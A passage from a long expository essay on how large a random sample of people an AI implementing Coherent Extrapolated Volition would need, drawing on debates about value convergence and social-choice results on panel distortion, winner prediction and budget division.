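This is positive, and the sample wrongly approves the plan, whenever *k* is less than *n*/201. A sample of 100 approves the plan if it contains no losers, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A sample of 300 approves it with no losers (4.9%) or one (14.9%), so 20% of the time. A sample of 1,000 contains ten losers on average and approves the plan if it contains four or fewer, which happens about 3% of the time.

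Accuracy improves unevenly as the sample grows. A sample of 200 gives the wrong sign 13% of the time, but a sample of 202 gives it 40% of the time, because with 202 people the gains are just large enough to outweigh one person's loss.

A majority vote on the same plan would hardly need a sample, since one random person would vote with the majority 99% of the time. But this population is among the hardest to sample when adding up how strongly people feel. A small random sample picks up the many people who mildly favor the plan but often misses the few who desperately oppose it. This is a particular problem for CEV, because Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block something than to bring it about, and thought the AI should be slow to accept a "yes" and listen carefully for a "no".

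If the designers have some idea who would lose, they can do much better without a bigger sample. They could draw 50 people from the group at risk and 50 from everyone else, then weight the two averages 1 to 99.

In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky uses similar arithmetic and credits the point to Thomas Cederborg. In a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, delegates for different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a random delegate decides. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Letting a random person decide is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than no future at all. The 1% can therefore demand everything in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to make a random dictator the fallback for the bargaining.

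### Would one person be enough?

A sample of one is a random dictator, and some people think nearly anyone would be an acceptable choice. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) argues that the vast majority of people, including those we call evil, would use the future to create flourishing and recognisably human lives if they could first become wiser and learn whatever they liked. Much of what a dictator does is necessary for staying in power, and he could stop once nobody threatened him. Dictators also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty. In Habryka's view, the contest for power mostly selects for competence, so the winners needn't be much worse than other people.

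This is a weaker claim than convergence. Habryka accepts that humans may diverge radically as they reflect, and says he would rather have his own values extrapolated than Putin's. He is comparing one person's future with an empty one, or with one shaped by an animal or a current AI system. A random person's future could be better than any of these, and that person could still be a very poor guide to what humanity would conclude.

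Several commenters doubted even the weaker claim. Thane Ruthenis thought that cruelty might be part of ordinary human values and survive reflection. Someone who wants sinners to burn because God commands it might stop wanting it if they learned that there is no God, but someone else might have come to see hell as just in itself. Ruthenis expected Putin's control of an advanced AI to be worse than extinction. Habryka replied that such wishes tend to be small in scale. A man who hates Bob can torture Bob on the old Earth while the rest of the universe flourishes. Habryka also thought that beings designed only to be dominated might not suffer, just as the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mindless mass of cells.

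Kaj Sotala didn't think hatred works that way. He said an obsessive hater is never satisfied and makes copies of Bob when Bob can't suffer any more. Habryka thought most people would recognise this as a malfunction and want to be rid of it. He accepted that an active taste for torture would be a harder case, and put the chance that Putin has one at about 3%. Zach Stein-Perlman worried that Putin might never reflect on his values at all.

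These probabilities are guesses. In a discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, one commenter guessed that about 1% of people are more sadistic than empathetic when under no pressure, and that the risk might rise to 10% for someone who had won absolute power. At 1%, a sample of one is better than nothing, on average, only if a sadist's future is less than 99 times as bad as an ordinary person's is good. The limit is about 32 times at 3% and 9 times at 10%. People who think extreme suffering outweighs almost any amount of happiness will reject this gamble even on Habryka's numbers.

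But a very small panel removes most of this risk. If 1% of people are sadists and three random people decide by majority, sadists control the result about three times in 10,000, compared with once in 100 when one random person decides. Three people are still far too few to estimate what humanity wants on any question that divides it.

### Do people's values converge?

There is no direct evidence about what people would conclude after ideal reflection, so the arguments rely on how people differ today and how reflection might affect those differences.

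In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Armstrong argued that the more an AI extrapolates, the harder it becomes to find agreement. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a total utilitarian (who wants the largest possible sum of happiness) may treat their neighbours in much the same way. Their ideologies better predict how they vote and give to charity, and best predict how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Each would find the others' ideal universe hellish. Because CEV is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, Armstrong expected these grand ideals to dominate the result.

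Yudkowsky replied that extrapolation should give a fundamentalist the AI's expectations about what will happen and ask how he would respond to concrete situations if he actually lived through them, rather than tell him that God doesn't exist and model him shouting back. Abstract ideals would then matter much less. He admitted that he hadn't worked this out when he first described CEV, and was still unsure how to balance what people declare against what they feel. Another commenter expected people to compromise on a joint goal, as they seem to have done more and more through history, instead of fighting over it.

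If Armstrong is right, one population can need very different sample sizes for different questions. A handful of people could be enough to decide how neighbours should treat each other, but deciding what to do with the galaxies might take thousands. He suggested first finding what people agree on, then extrapolating only that. The designers could then sample people's present values, which are easier to learn. But people's shared views about everyday conduct may include very little about galaxies, and extrapolating those views further won't necessarily produce an answer about what to do with them.

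*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, makes a longer case against convergence. It begins with reasons for optimism about it. People with very different worldviews want health, wealth and freedom. Some moral disputes are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Attitudes to slavery and to women have improved in many places, and advanced AI could correct mistakes in everyone's reasoning.

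They find these reasons weak, partly because health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, so wanting them reveals little about people's final goals. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases. Once technology has cured them, the first may want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which the second may consider almost worthless. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

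People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start in the same spot and each walk 10 metres are still close together, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as an at least partly random walk. If it were completely random, the variance of people's positions would grow in proportion to the number of steps, and so would the sample needed to estimate their average to a given precision. Reflecting a hundred times as long would require a sample a hundred times as large. If something keeps pulling people towards a common point, such as arguments that are better than their rivals, the spread stops growing and may shrink.

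Whether reflection pulls people towards agreement depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. If there are moral facts, careful thinkers might all discover them, although Forethought warns that the truth could be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on it. If there are none, people have to fill in many details for themselves. Even two people who want to maximise happiness may disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They may also disagree about how to reflect, for example how much an elegant theory should count against a strong intuition.

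*No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier essay in the same series, suggests that the value of a future is a product of many factors. If so, small disagreements matter a lot. Suppose your ideal future scores 95% by my standards on each of 100 factors. Multiplied together, the scores come to about 0.6%, so I would consider your utopia almost worthless even though we agree about nearly everything.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that either almost nobody converges, or a good share of humans, aliens and AIs all do. They think it less plausible that humans converge with one another but not with other minds, since shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. That middle case is the only one in which a small sample would be enough and would need to be human. The designers need a large sample if almost nobody converges, and could almost as well consult a sensible AI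 if many kinds of mind do. The argument is convincing for the fine details of an ideal future. For cruder questions, such as whether everyone should die, the target is wide, and shared human preferences may be enough to reach it.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that even one person's reflection could lead to different values. To know everything relevant, he would have to become something like a being with a galaxy-sized brain, and this "galaxy Joe" might want things the present Joe can't understand. Different routes could produce different galaxy Joes. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist it converts will endorse his new outlook, and one who never reads it will be glad he didn't. Carlsmith can't find a neutral way to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel. He allows that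 many procedures may lead to similar results, or at least show patterns. For example, few of his possible selves are likely to want as much helium as possible. But he thinks people must partly create their values and can't just wait to find out what an idealized self would say.

Some of the variation in a sample lies within each person. If 60 of 100 people reach a certain conclusion, 60% of humanity may be certain to reach it, or everyone may have a 60% chance of reaching it, depending on what they read first. Both populations would produce the same sample, and only repeating the same person's reflection by different routes can distinguish them. If the designers choose one route for everybody, the results will be more uniform, but that choice will have partly determined them, and a larger sample can't reveal this.

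### Acting only where values cohere

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts only where people's values converge, and he didn't assume that they would. He suggested three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation: spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. She might agree at once, agree only after a long education, or find it incomprehensible.

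All three weaken the case for doing something more than they weaken the case for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should keep options open. If spread and muddle are too great overall, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. Arbital adds that if an AI finds no agreement even about not being killed, its designers have probably extrapolated people in a silly way.

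This rule changes which questions are hard to settle with a sample. Suppose the AI acts only if at least 80% of people agree (Yudkowsky gave no such figure). If people are split 51/49, the AI should do nothing, and a random sample of 100 is enough because it will almost never show 80% agreement by chance. The hard cases are close to the threshold. If the true figure is 79%, a sample of 100 will reach 80% nearly half the time, and it takes about 4,500 people to reduce that chance to 5%.

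### When a small sample mistakes its own agreement for humanity's

Acting only on agreement is risky with a small sample, because its members can easily all agree when humanity doesn't. A sample of one can't show any disagreement. Two people's answers are closer to their own mean than to humanity's, so their squared distances from it are on average only half the population's variance. Statisticians correct for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, but the estimate is still zero if both people give the same answer. If ten random people all agree, the designers can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of humanity would disagree.

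The problem gets worse when the AI looks for agreement on many questions at once. Suppose reflection leaves humanity evenly divided on 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Five random people will be unanimous on about 62 of them, since the chance of five matching answers is 2 × (½)⁵, or one in 16. An AI that trusts the five will act on about 62 questions when it should have left people alone. Ten people will be unanimous on about two of the questions, and twenty will almost certainly be unanimous on none.

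Agreement is even weaker evidence if the members have influenced one another or were alike to begin with. For example, an AI company's staff may mistake what they have in common for human nature. Forethought similarly points out that we should expect values to seem to have improved over the centuries, because we judge the past by standards we learned from the present.

The designers can catch accidental agreement by drawing a second sample and keeping only the conclusions that both samples support. In the example with 1,000 questions, a second group of five would unanimously give the same answer as the first group on only about two of the 62 questions. If both groups come from the same country, though, the designers will still keep anything that nearly everyone in that country believes.

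## Choosing one option from a list: how many people are enough

Many questions about the future have more than two possible answers. If humanity had to choose between a thousand plans for the galaxies, a panel might well choose differently from everyone as a whole, but this would hardly matter if people liked the panel's choice almost as much. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) ask in *Can a Few Decide for Many?* how large a random panel must be for its choice to be nearly as good as the best one. They had citizens' assemblies in mind, so applying their results to extrapolated values takes some extra assumptions. In their notation, *n* is the population size, *k* the panel size and *m* the number of options.

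### Cost as distance

The model places people and options in a metric space, which is a set of points with a distance between every two. Distances are the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality, which means that going directly between two points is never longer than going through a third. An option is worse for a person the farther it is from her, and its social cost is the sum of its distances from everyone. The panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance from its members.

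Caragiannis and colleagues judge a way of drawing panels by its distortion. They divide the expected social cost of the panel's choice by the social cost of the best option, and the distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all arrangements of people and options. A distortion of 1 means that the panel always does as well as the whole population could.

They illustrate the ratio with ten people and three options, whose social costs are 101, 39 and 49. The second option is best. If the panel consists of persons 1 and 2, it chooses the first option, which costs 101/39, or 2.59 times as much as necessary. Persons 5 and 8 would choose the best one. Of the 45 possible pairs, 17 choose the first option, 18 the second and 10 the third (if ties go to the first). The expected cost is therefore

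(17 × 101 + 18 × 39 + 10 × 49) / 45 ≈ 64.6

which is about 1.66 times 39. This is the ratio for one arrangement. In the worst arrangement of ten people, it approaches 2.6 for random pairs.

### Why one random person costs at most three times the minimum

Caragiannis and colleagues call a selection method fair if everyone has the same chance, *k*/*n*, of joining the panel. They prove that every fair method has a distortion of at most 3 − 2*k*/*n*. The proof uses little more than the triangle inequality. Let B be the best option for the population, A the panel's choice, and D the distance between them.

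The panel chose A over B, so its members are on average no farther from A than from B. Each of the *n* − *k* other people could reach A by way of B, so A is at most D farther from her than B is. D is at most any panel member's distance from A plus her distance from B. Averaged over the panel, that sum is at most twice the members' average distance from B, which in a fair draw is expected to equal the population's average. The expected extra cost to outsiders is therefore at most 2(*n* − *k*)/*n* times the social cost of B, so the expected social cost of A is at most 3 − 2*k*/*n* times that of B.

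With *k* = 1 this is random dictatorship, where one random person chooses the option. On average, the total distance between that option and people's ideals is at most three times the minimum, or at most twice the minimum if everyone's own ideal is on the list.

Under the formula, a larger panel barely improves the guarantee, which is 2.99999975 for 1,000 people out of eight billion. No proof can improve this figure if the list can be of any length. Suppose that each possible panel has its own option at distance 3 from its members and 9 from everyone else, while one shared option is slightly more than 3 from everybody. Each panel slightly prefers its own option, although that option is on average nearly three times as far from the population as the shared one. This example needs a separate option for each of the roughly 10⁷³³⁵ possible panels of 1,000 people, and shorter lists allow much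 better guarantees.

Choosing the panel at random also matters. If a fixed rule picks a small panel, the distortion can be almost 5, because the options might happen to suit exactly those people.

### How the panel grows with the list

An equal chance for each person isn't enough to make a large panel accurate. Suppose half the population lives at one point and half at another, and a coin toss decides which half becomes the panel. Everyone has a 50% chance of selection, but the distortion can approach 2 even though the panel contains half of humanity. Uniform selection avoids this by making every possible panel of *k* people equally likely. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the panel's expected cost is then within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum if *k* is of order

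ε⁻² ln(*m*/ε)

The size of the population has dropped out, as it does for polls, and the number of options enters only through its logarithm.

The proof compares B with each worse option A in turn. For each person, it takes her distance from B minus her distance from A. By the triangle inequality, this difference lies between −D and D, where D is the distance between A and B. Because B is better, the differences average less than zero over the population. The panel can choose A only if its members' differences add up to zero or more. Serfling's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for draws without repeats, limits the chance of drawing such a panel. If people's average distance from A is more than 1 + ε/2 times their average distance from B, the average difference is at most −εD/5, and the chance is at most exp(−*k*ε²/50). Adding up this chance over all the options puts the logarithm of *m*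 in the required panel size.

Extremely bad options need a separate argument because an option's cost can be millions of times the minimum, so even a small chance of choosing it could greatly raise the average cost. If option A is at least 73 times as costly as B, the panel would choose A only if people far from B filled at least a third of its seats. That is unlikely, because if many people were far from B, B would be costly too.

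Like Qiu's formula, ε⁻² ln(*m*/ε) omits a constant, so it gives no headcount by itself. The steps of the proof do supply one: (50/ε²) ln(144*m*/ε) people are enough. (The printed proof has 12.5 in place of 50, because it uses D where Serfling's inequality requires the full range of 2D. The order of magnitude is unaffected.)

| Options | Panel sufficient for 50% extra cost | Panel sufficient for 10% extra cost |
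|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,300 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 48,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 71,000 |
| 1 million | 3,900 | 105,000 |

These panels are probably much larger than necessary, but Caragiannis and colleagues also prove a lower bound of nearly the same order, which holds for every way of selecting a panel. In their construction, one shared option is at distance 2 − 4ε from everybody. Each of the other options is at distance 1 from a random half of the population and 3 from the rest, so its average distance is 2, which is slightly worse. But if there are enough of these options, one will happen to be close to well over half the panel. The panel will then choose it over the shared option, for the same reason that a designer may choose a rule that guesses.

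The two bounds are far apart in practice. The lower bound applies to lists of at least about ten million options and to ε up to 1/30. At those limits, it shows that 50 people are too few, while the upper bound is 1.1 million. A direct calculation for the same construction, using the normal approximation, shows that even about 1,500 people are too few, which still leaves a several-hundredfold gap.

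### The unluckiest panel

The guarantee is for the average over draws, and an individual panel can do much worse. Suppose that *k* people are at option A, everyone else is at option B, and the options are 1 apart. If the panel consists of those *k* people, it picks A, whose total distance from everyone is (*n* − *k*)/*k* times the minimum. For 1,000 people out of eight billion, this ratio is about eight million. Uniform selection can produce such a panel, but the chance is far below one in a googol.

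An algorithm called Fair Greedy Capture gives everyone the same chance of selection and ensures that no large, close-knit group is left off the panel. It grows a ball around every person at the same speed until some ball contains *n*/*k* people (rounded up), or eight million in this example. It puts one of them on the panel at random, sets the others aside and continues with the people who remain. It fills any empty seats by further random draws. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with three or more members, even the worst panel this algorithm can draw chooses an option whose total distance from everyone is at most 127 times the minimum. With one or two members there is no such limit. For the average over draws, they show that a panel of order ε⁻³ ln(*m*/ε) is enough, which is a weaker guarantee than the one for uniform selection.

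The algorithm needs to know everyone's position, which is a serious drawback for CEV. If positions are extrapolated values, the AI would have to extrapolate the values of all eight billion people just to choose which 1,000 people's values to extrapolate. It could instead use information that is easier to get, such as people's present opinions. But the factor of 127 would then apply to distances between those opinions, and present opinions may be a poor guide to what people would want after reflection.

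Caragiannis and colleagues compared uniform selection with Fair Greedy Capture on survey data from 32,561 people in the United States in 1994 and 2,498 in Austria in 2018. They computed distances between people from characteristics such as sex and education, using ten random sets of weights, and drew 50 panels for each. The options were the people themselves, so a panel's choice was the person closest to its members, and the best choice was the person closest to the whole population. They then divided the panel's choice's distance from the population by the best choice's distance. For both methods, the average ratio fell towards 1 as the panel grew to 40 members, faster in Austria than in the United States. Fair Greedy Capture did better for panels of three or more. Uniform selection produced more panels whose choice was much farther from the population than the best one, especially in the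 American data, where about 8.3% of people shared exactly the same characteristics and some panels included too few of them.

This is encouraging for small panels, but nobody in the experiment deliberated or expressed an opinion. The researchers attribute the slower American result to the longer list of options. But the logarithm of the list's length is only a third larger, and the populations also differ in how people are spread out, so the data don't isolate the effect of *m*.

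### Many yes-or-no issues at once

A list can be enormous because it combines the answers to many separate questions. *Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) studies a random panel that decides each yes-or-no issue by majority. A person's loss is the number of issues decided against her. The worst-case ratio is 2 − 2/*n* for a panel of one, 1.316 for three people, and at most 1 + 3.64/√*k* for *k* people.

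The number of issues makes no difference. A hundred issues have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, but the total cost is a sum over issues, and the ratio of two such sums can't exceed the largest ratio on any single issue. This argument requires people's preferences to be separable, meaning that what someone wants on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out. It also applies only to the total cost. Estimating the score of every one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations takes a larger sample, as with candidate rules.

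The formula also overestimates the worst-case extra cost. For 101 people it gives up to 36%, while calculating the worst split directly gives about 4%. By direct calculation, 19 people are enough to keep the extra cost below 10%, compared with about 1,300 under the formula and 40,000 under the general bound for two options.

Meir and colleagues also ask when it stops being worthwhile to consult more people. If consulting one person on one issue costs *c* times as much as one person suffers from one wrong decision, the best panel size is proportional to (*n*/*c*)^(2/3). The population size, *n*, matters because a mistake of the same relative size hurts more people in a larger population. Using the worst-case loss of 0.17/√*k* per person for a panel of *k* people, the best size for eight billion people is about 770,000 when *c* = 1 and about 77 when *c* is a million. Expensive extrapolation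 could therefore justify a small panel, but someone would have to estimate the cost of a wrong decision about the future.

Each panel member can be given a weight according to how many people's views are closest to hers. With a single issue, this works extremely well, since the panel goes wrong only if it contains nobody from the majority. But finding everyone's closest representative amounts to counting everyone's vote. With many issues, the weights can do harm. A like-minded bloc may attract followers who disagree even more with one another, and the worst-case ratio stays at 9/8 or more however large the panel is. Meir and colleagues prove that if a method chooses and weights members using only the distances between people, and the panel decides each issue separately, its worst case over any number of issues is no better than that of a uniform draw with majority voting. The good results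 of Fair Greedy Capture on survey data are consistent with this, since they weren't worst cases.

### Finding the same winner

Some designers might insist that the panel pick exactly the option humanity would pick. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, calculate how many random votes are needed to predict an election's winner with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They assume a margin of victory of at least ε*n* votes, meaning that at least that many votes would have to be altered to change the winner. Without some margin, one vote might decide the election, and a reliable prediction would require counting every vote.

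The sample depends on the voting rule. These are the orders of magnitude that they prove sufficient:

| Rule | Sufficient sample |
|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices wins) | (1/ε²) log(1/δ) |
| Borda (points for each place in a ranking) | (1/ε²) log(*m*/δ) |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | (1/ε²) log³(*m*/δ) |
| Single transferable vote (repeatedly eliminate the last option and transfer its votes) | (*m*²/ε²)(*m* + log(1/δ)) |
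| Any rule that uses only the share of voters with each ranking | (*m*!²/ε²) log(*m*!/δ) |

If two options split the vote 55/45, a margin of 5% of the votes, about 270 people are enough. Under plurality, adding more options doesn't change the order of magnitude of the required sample. Vote shares add to 100%, so only a few options can be serious contenders, and a minor option's share varies little between samples.

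The last row covers almost any rule but needs a very large sample. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives the bound with its constant, showing that (9*m*!²/2ε²) ln(2*m*!/δ) votes suffice. For six options, a 5% margin and 95% confidence, that is 9.6 billion votes, more than there are people. The bound is too loose to be useful in this case because *m*! counts every possible ranking of the options.

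The designers wouldn't know the margin in advance. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (2026) describes an algorithm that checks whether the gap between the two leading estimates is large enough to trust and samples more votes if it isn't. They could enlarge a panel in the same way. Near-ties would still require a huge panel. Judging the choice by its distortion avoids this problem, because distortion measures how bad a mistake is.

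### Does a panel find its own best option?

The guarantee of 1 + ε assumes that the panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its members, which a vote can fail to do. Suppose the options are at 0 and 9 on a line, two members are at 4 and a third is at 10. The two members at 4 slightly prefer the option at 0, so it wins a vote. Its total distance is 4 + 4 + 10 = 18, whereas the total for the option at 9 is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. To find the better option, the first two members must recognise how much more the third cares and give way to her.

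If a panel has only its members' rankings, no deterministic voting rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, even if everybody votes. With the best such rule, a panel of order ε⁻² ln(*m*/ε) gets within ε of 3. The same panel would get within ε of 1 if it knew the distances and minimised them.

In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) doubt that a large panel would find its best option through conversation. They cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people began to conform in groups of around five, and organisational research suggesting that discussion becomes less candid in groups of more than eight. Brustle and colleagues add that a panel may reach only an approximately good decision, because members may run out of time, behave strategically (for example, by exaggerating how much they care), or reject the option with the lowest total cost as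 unfair to some members.

Goel and colleagues instead propose many small groups. Each group compares two options and reports which has the smaller total distance from its members, and Copeland's rule combines the reports. With groups of three, the distortion is at most 2.78, which is lower than any deterministic rule can guarantee from individual rankings. As groups grow, the distortion's excess over 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is now the size of each group. A single group often errs, but the result depends only on which option most groups favour in each comparison. As groups grow, the distribution of their average preferences approaches a symmetrical bell curve, so most groups come to agree with the population's average, except when the two options are nearly equal in total distance from the population.

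The size of each group doesn't depend on the number of options, but the number of groups still grows with log *m*, so the whole exercise needs about as many people as one large panel. Goel and colleagues also prove a lower bound on distortion, which means groups of seven can't guarantee a distortion below about 1.29, whatever deterministic rule combines their verdicts. Getting much closer to 1 may require groups of more than eight people, the size at which they say conversation starts to suffer.

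The psychological evidence is about ordinary meetings. If people reflect alone and an AI then works out each person's distance from every option, they don't need to talk to each other, so conformity and exaggeration don't arise. The AI would still have to measure everyone's distances in a common unit, which is the old problem of comparing how much different people care.

### If extrapolated values formed a metric space

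For the theorems to apply to CEV, people's reflected preferences must behave like distances. This is easy to imagine for a question with a natural scale. If Alice would leave 30% of the galaxies untouched and Bob 50%, an option of 40% is equally far from both. But the triangle inequality also limits how strongly anyone can prefer one option to another. The difference between a person's distances to two options can't exceed the distance between those options, which is the same for everyone.

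Suppose a sadist who might be chosen as the random dictator would be perfectly content in a hell that other people would find terrible, while they would be content in a good future. In a metric space, the good future must then be as far from him as hell is from them, which means he would suffer as much in the good future as they would in hell. Random dictatorship can therefore have a distortion of at most 3 and still be an appalling gamble. If the good future would only slightly disappoint him, his preferences don't fit in the metric space, and the theorem's bound doesn't apply.

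Even when intense preferences do fit, the ratio can hide them. In the plan from which 99% of people gain 0.5 and 1% lose 100, the losers' preferences imply that the plan is at least 100 away from the status quo. Everyone else's distances to the two options must then add up to at least 100 and differ by only 0.5, so they are at least 49.75 from the plan and 50.25 from the status quo. At those minimum distances, the total for every 100 people is 99 × 49.75 + 100 = 5,025.25 for the plan and 99 × 50.25 = 4,974.75 for the status quo. Wrongly adopting the plan raises the total by only 1%, so a panel could ruin one person in a hundred every time and still meet a 10% guarantee.

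A low distortion doesn't mean that people will be happy with the result, either. Suppose everyone has a different ideal future and considers every other future equally worthless, much as in the argument that small disagreements can destroy nearly all of a future's value. Each option on the list is then at distance 0 from one person and 1 from everyone else. All the options have the same social cost, so letting one randomly chosen person decide gives a distortion of exactly 1, even though everyone else gets a future they consider worthless.

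## Dividing resources between values, and the risk of an unrepresentative panel

A panel could divide resources between different aims instead of picking a single future, so that people who would find each other's ideal futures worthless each get part of what they want. Resources can be divided in infinitely many ways, so a bound that grows with the number of options doesn't apply directly. Brustle and colleagues cover this case with bounds on panel complexity, the panel size needed to guarantee a stated accuracy. They also work out how likely a random panel is to choose something far from what would suit the population best.

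### Measuring how well a panel matches the population

We can picture people's answers to a question as sand spread along a scale from 0 to 1, with one pile for the panel and another of equal weight for the population. The Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work of moving some of the sand is the fraction moved times the distance it travels.

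Suppose five people say what share of the galaxies to leave untouched, and their answers are 0, ½, ½, ½ and 1. If a panel of two people both say ½, a fifth of the panel's weight must move half a unit to each end to match the population, so the Wasserstein distance is 2 × 0.2 × ½ = 0.2. If the panel's answers are 0 and 1, three-tenths of the weight must move half a unit from each end to the middle, so the distance is 2 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.3. Both panels have the same average as the population, ½, so the average doesn't show that the second panel resembles the population less.

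Brustle and colleagues call a panel ε-representative of a feature, such as people's answers to one question, if this distance is at most ε. The panel's average is then also within ε of the population's. For a random panel to be ε-representative of ℓ features at once with probability 1 − δ, they show that it is enough to have a number of people of order

(log ℓ + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The formula omits a constant, but the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result, supplies one. If the population is much larger than the panel, a panel of the same size as for scoring ℓ candidate rules is enough, or about 2,100 people for a thousand features with ε and δ both at 0.05. By these bounds, matching the whole spread of answers takes no more people than matching the average.

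Matching the spread is useful when a panel can choose several things. Suppose humanity could found several societies, each somewhere on a scale from traditional to radically new, and everyone joined the nearest one. If the five people above can have two societies, a panel with positions 0 and 1 would put them at the two ends. The three people in the middle would then be half a unit from either society, making the average distance 0.3. Putting one society in the middle and the other at either end would reduce it to 0.1. Brustle and colleagues prove that the expected extra distance from using a panel's choice is never more than the expected Wasserstein distance between panel and population. On a line, this is at most 1/(2√*k*) for a panel of *k* people. So a panel of 100 keeps the expected extra distance within 5% of the length of the scale, however many societies there are. The guarantee is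 weaker if people's values differ in many ways at once, because the Wasserstein distance then shrinks more slowly as the panel grows.

### Dividing a budget among aims

In the budget model, a panel divides an amount *B* among *m* projects, each of which can receive between 0 and 1. For the far future, the projects might be wilderness, art, knowledge and longer lives. Each person's dissatisfaction with a division is a number between 0 and 1. Giving more to a project never raises anyone's dissatisfaction, and moving resources never changes it by more than the total amount moved.

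Brustle and colleagues show that the expected average cost of the panel's choice is within ε of the lowest possible if the panel has a number of people of order

*m* log(1/ε) / ε²

The proof replaces the infinitely many divisions with a fine grid of about (1/ε)ᵐ of them. Each person's cost for each division on the grid is a feature, so the logarithm of the number of features is about *m* log(1/ε). A panel that represents all these features judges every division on the grid almost as the population would. Any other division is close to one on the grid, so each person's cost is nearly the same for both.

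The panel doesn't have to find the division that is best for its members. If its members' loss under the division it chooses is at most ρ times their minimum plus τ, the population's expected loss is at most ρ times its own minimum plus τ + ε. The ρ and τ account for the panel's imperfect deliberation, and sampling adds only ε.

The proof doesn't use the assumption that more resources can't make anyone worse off, so the bound still holds if some people hate other people's aims. But it requires everyone's losses to fit on the same scale from 0 to 1. If a few people could lose 100 times as much as anyone else, everyone else's losses would fall between 0 and 0.01, and an error of 0.05 would be larger than any of them.

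They also prove that the panel needs on the order of *m*/ε² people, so its size must grow in proportion to the number of aims. For example, suppose there are 100 aims in 50 rival pairs, and enough resources to fully fund half the aims. Each person cares about only one aim, and each pair matters to 2% of humanity, who split 55/45 between its two aims. A panel of 100 has about two members who care about each pair, and it identifies the more popular aim in only about 55% of the pairs. Getting 95% of the pairs right takes about 270 members per pair, or 13,500 people altogether.

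Meir and colleagues found that the number of yes-or-no issues did not affect the panel size, but in their case each panel member had a view on every issue. Here each member provides information about only one pair. The designers would therefore need to know whether reflection makes people care about many of the same aims or leaves each person attached to a few of her own.

The extra cost of ε is a fixed amount, whereas the guarantee for a list of options was a percentage of the minimum. No panel smaller than the whole population can guarantee a percentage here. Suppose everyone is content with any division except one woman, who wants all the resources to go to one particular value, either wilderness or art. Giving everything to that value satisfies everybody, so the minimum cost is zero. A panel without her can't tell which value she wants, and any mistake exceeds the minimum by an infinite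 percentage. Brustle and colleagues use much the same case in their proof. Her entire loss adds only one eight-billionth to the average cost per person, but it may matter a great deal to her.

### Giving each group its share

The division with the lowest total loss can leave a large minority with nothing. Suppose 60% of people care only about wilderness and 40% only about art, and each person's loss is the share of resources that her aim doesn't get. Giving everything to wilderness minimizes the total loss.

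Economists use a fairness condition called the core to rule this out. A division is in the core if no group could take its proportional share of the budget and spend it so that every member does better. In the example, the 40% could take 40% of the resources and spend them all on art, so a division that gives them nothing isn't in the core. The only division in the core gives 60% to wilderness and 40% to art.

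Brustle and colleagues prove that fairness on the panel carries over to the population. If the panel has a number of people of order

(*m* log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

and chooses a division that is in the core for its own members, then with probability 1 − δ the division is nearly in the core for everyone. "Nearly" means that no group could make each of its members better off by more than ε, even by spending its proportional share minus a fraction ε of the budget. In the example with wilderness and art, this is just polling error. A panel of 1,000 would give art between 37% and 43% of the resources in about 95% of draws.

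Groups smaller than a fraction ε of humanity get no protection, because subtracting ε from their share leaves nothing. To protect a community of 800,000 people, or one in ten thousand, ε would have to be below 0.0001. Then 1/ε² is over 100 million, and the panel size is that number multiplied by *m* log(1/ε) and an unknown constant.

Small groups might be better represented if there were many panels. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) examines whether a permanent assembly can, over time, represent groups too small for a seat on every panel. By a common standard of proportionality, one seat on a panel of 1,000 corresponds to eight million people, so a community of 800,000 might expect a seat on one panel in ten. Having many panels wouldn't help if a single one made an irreversible decision.

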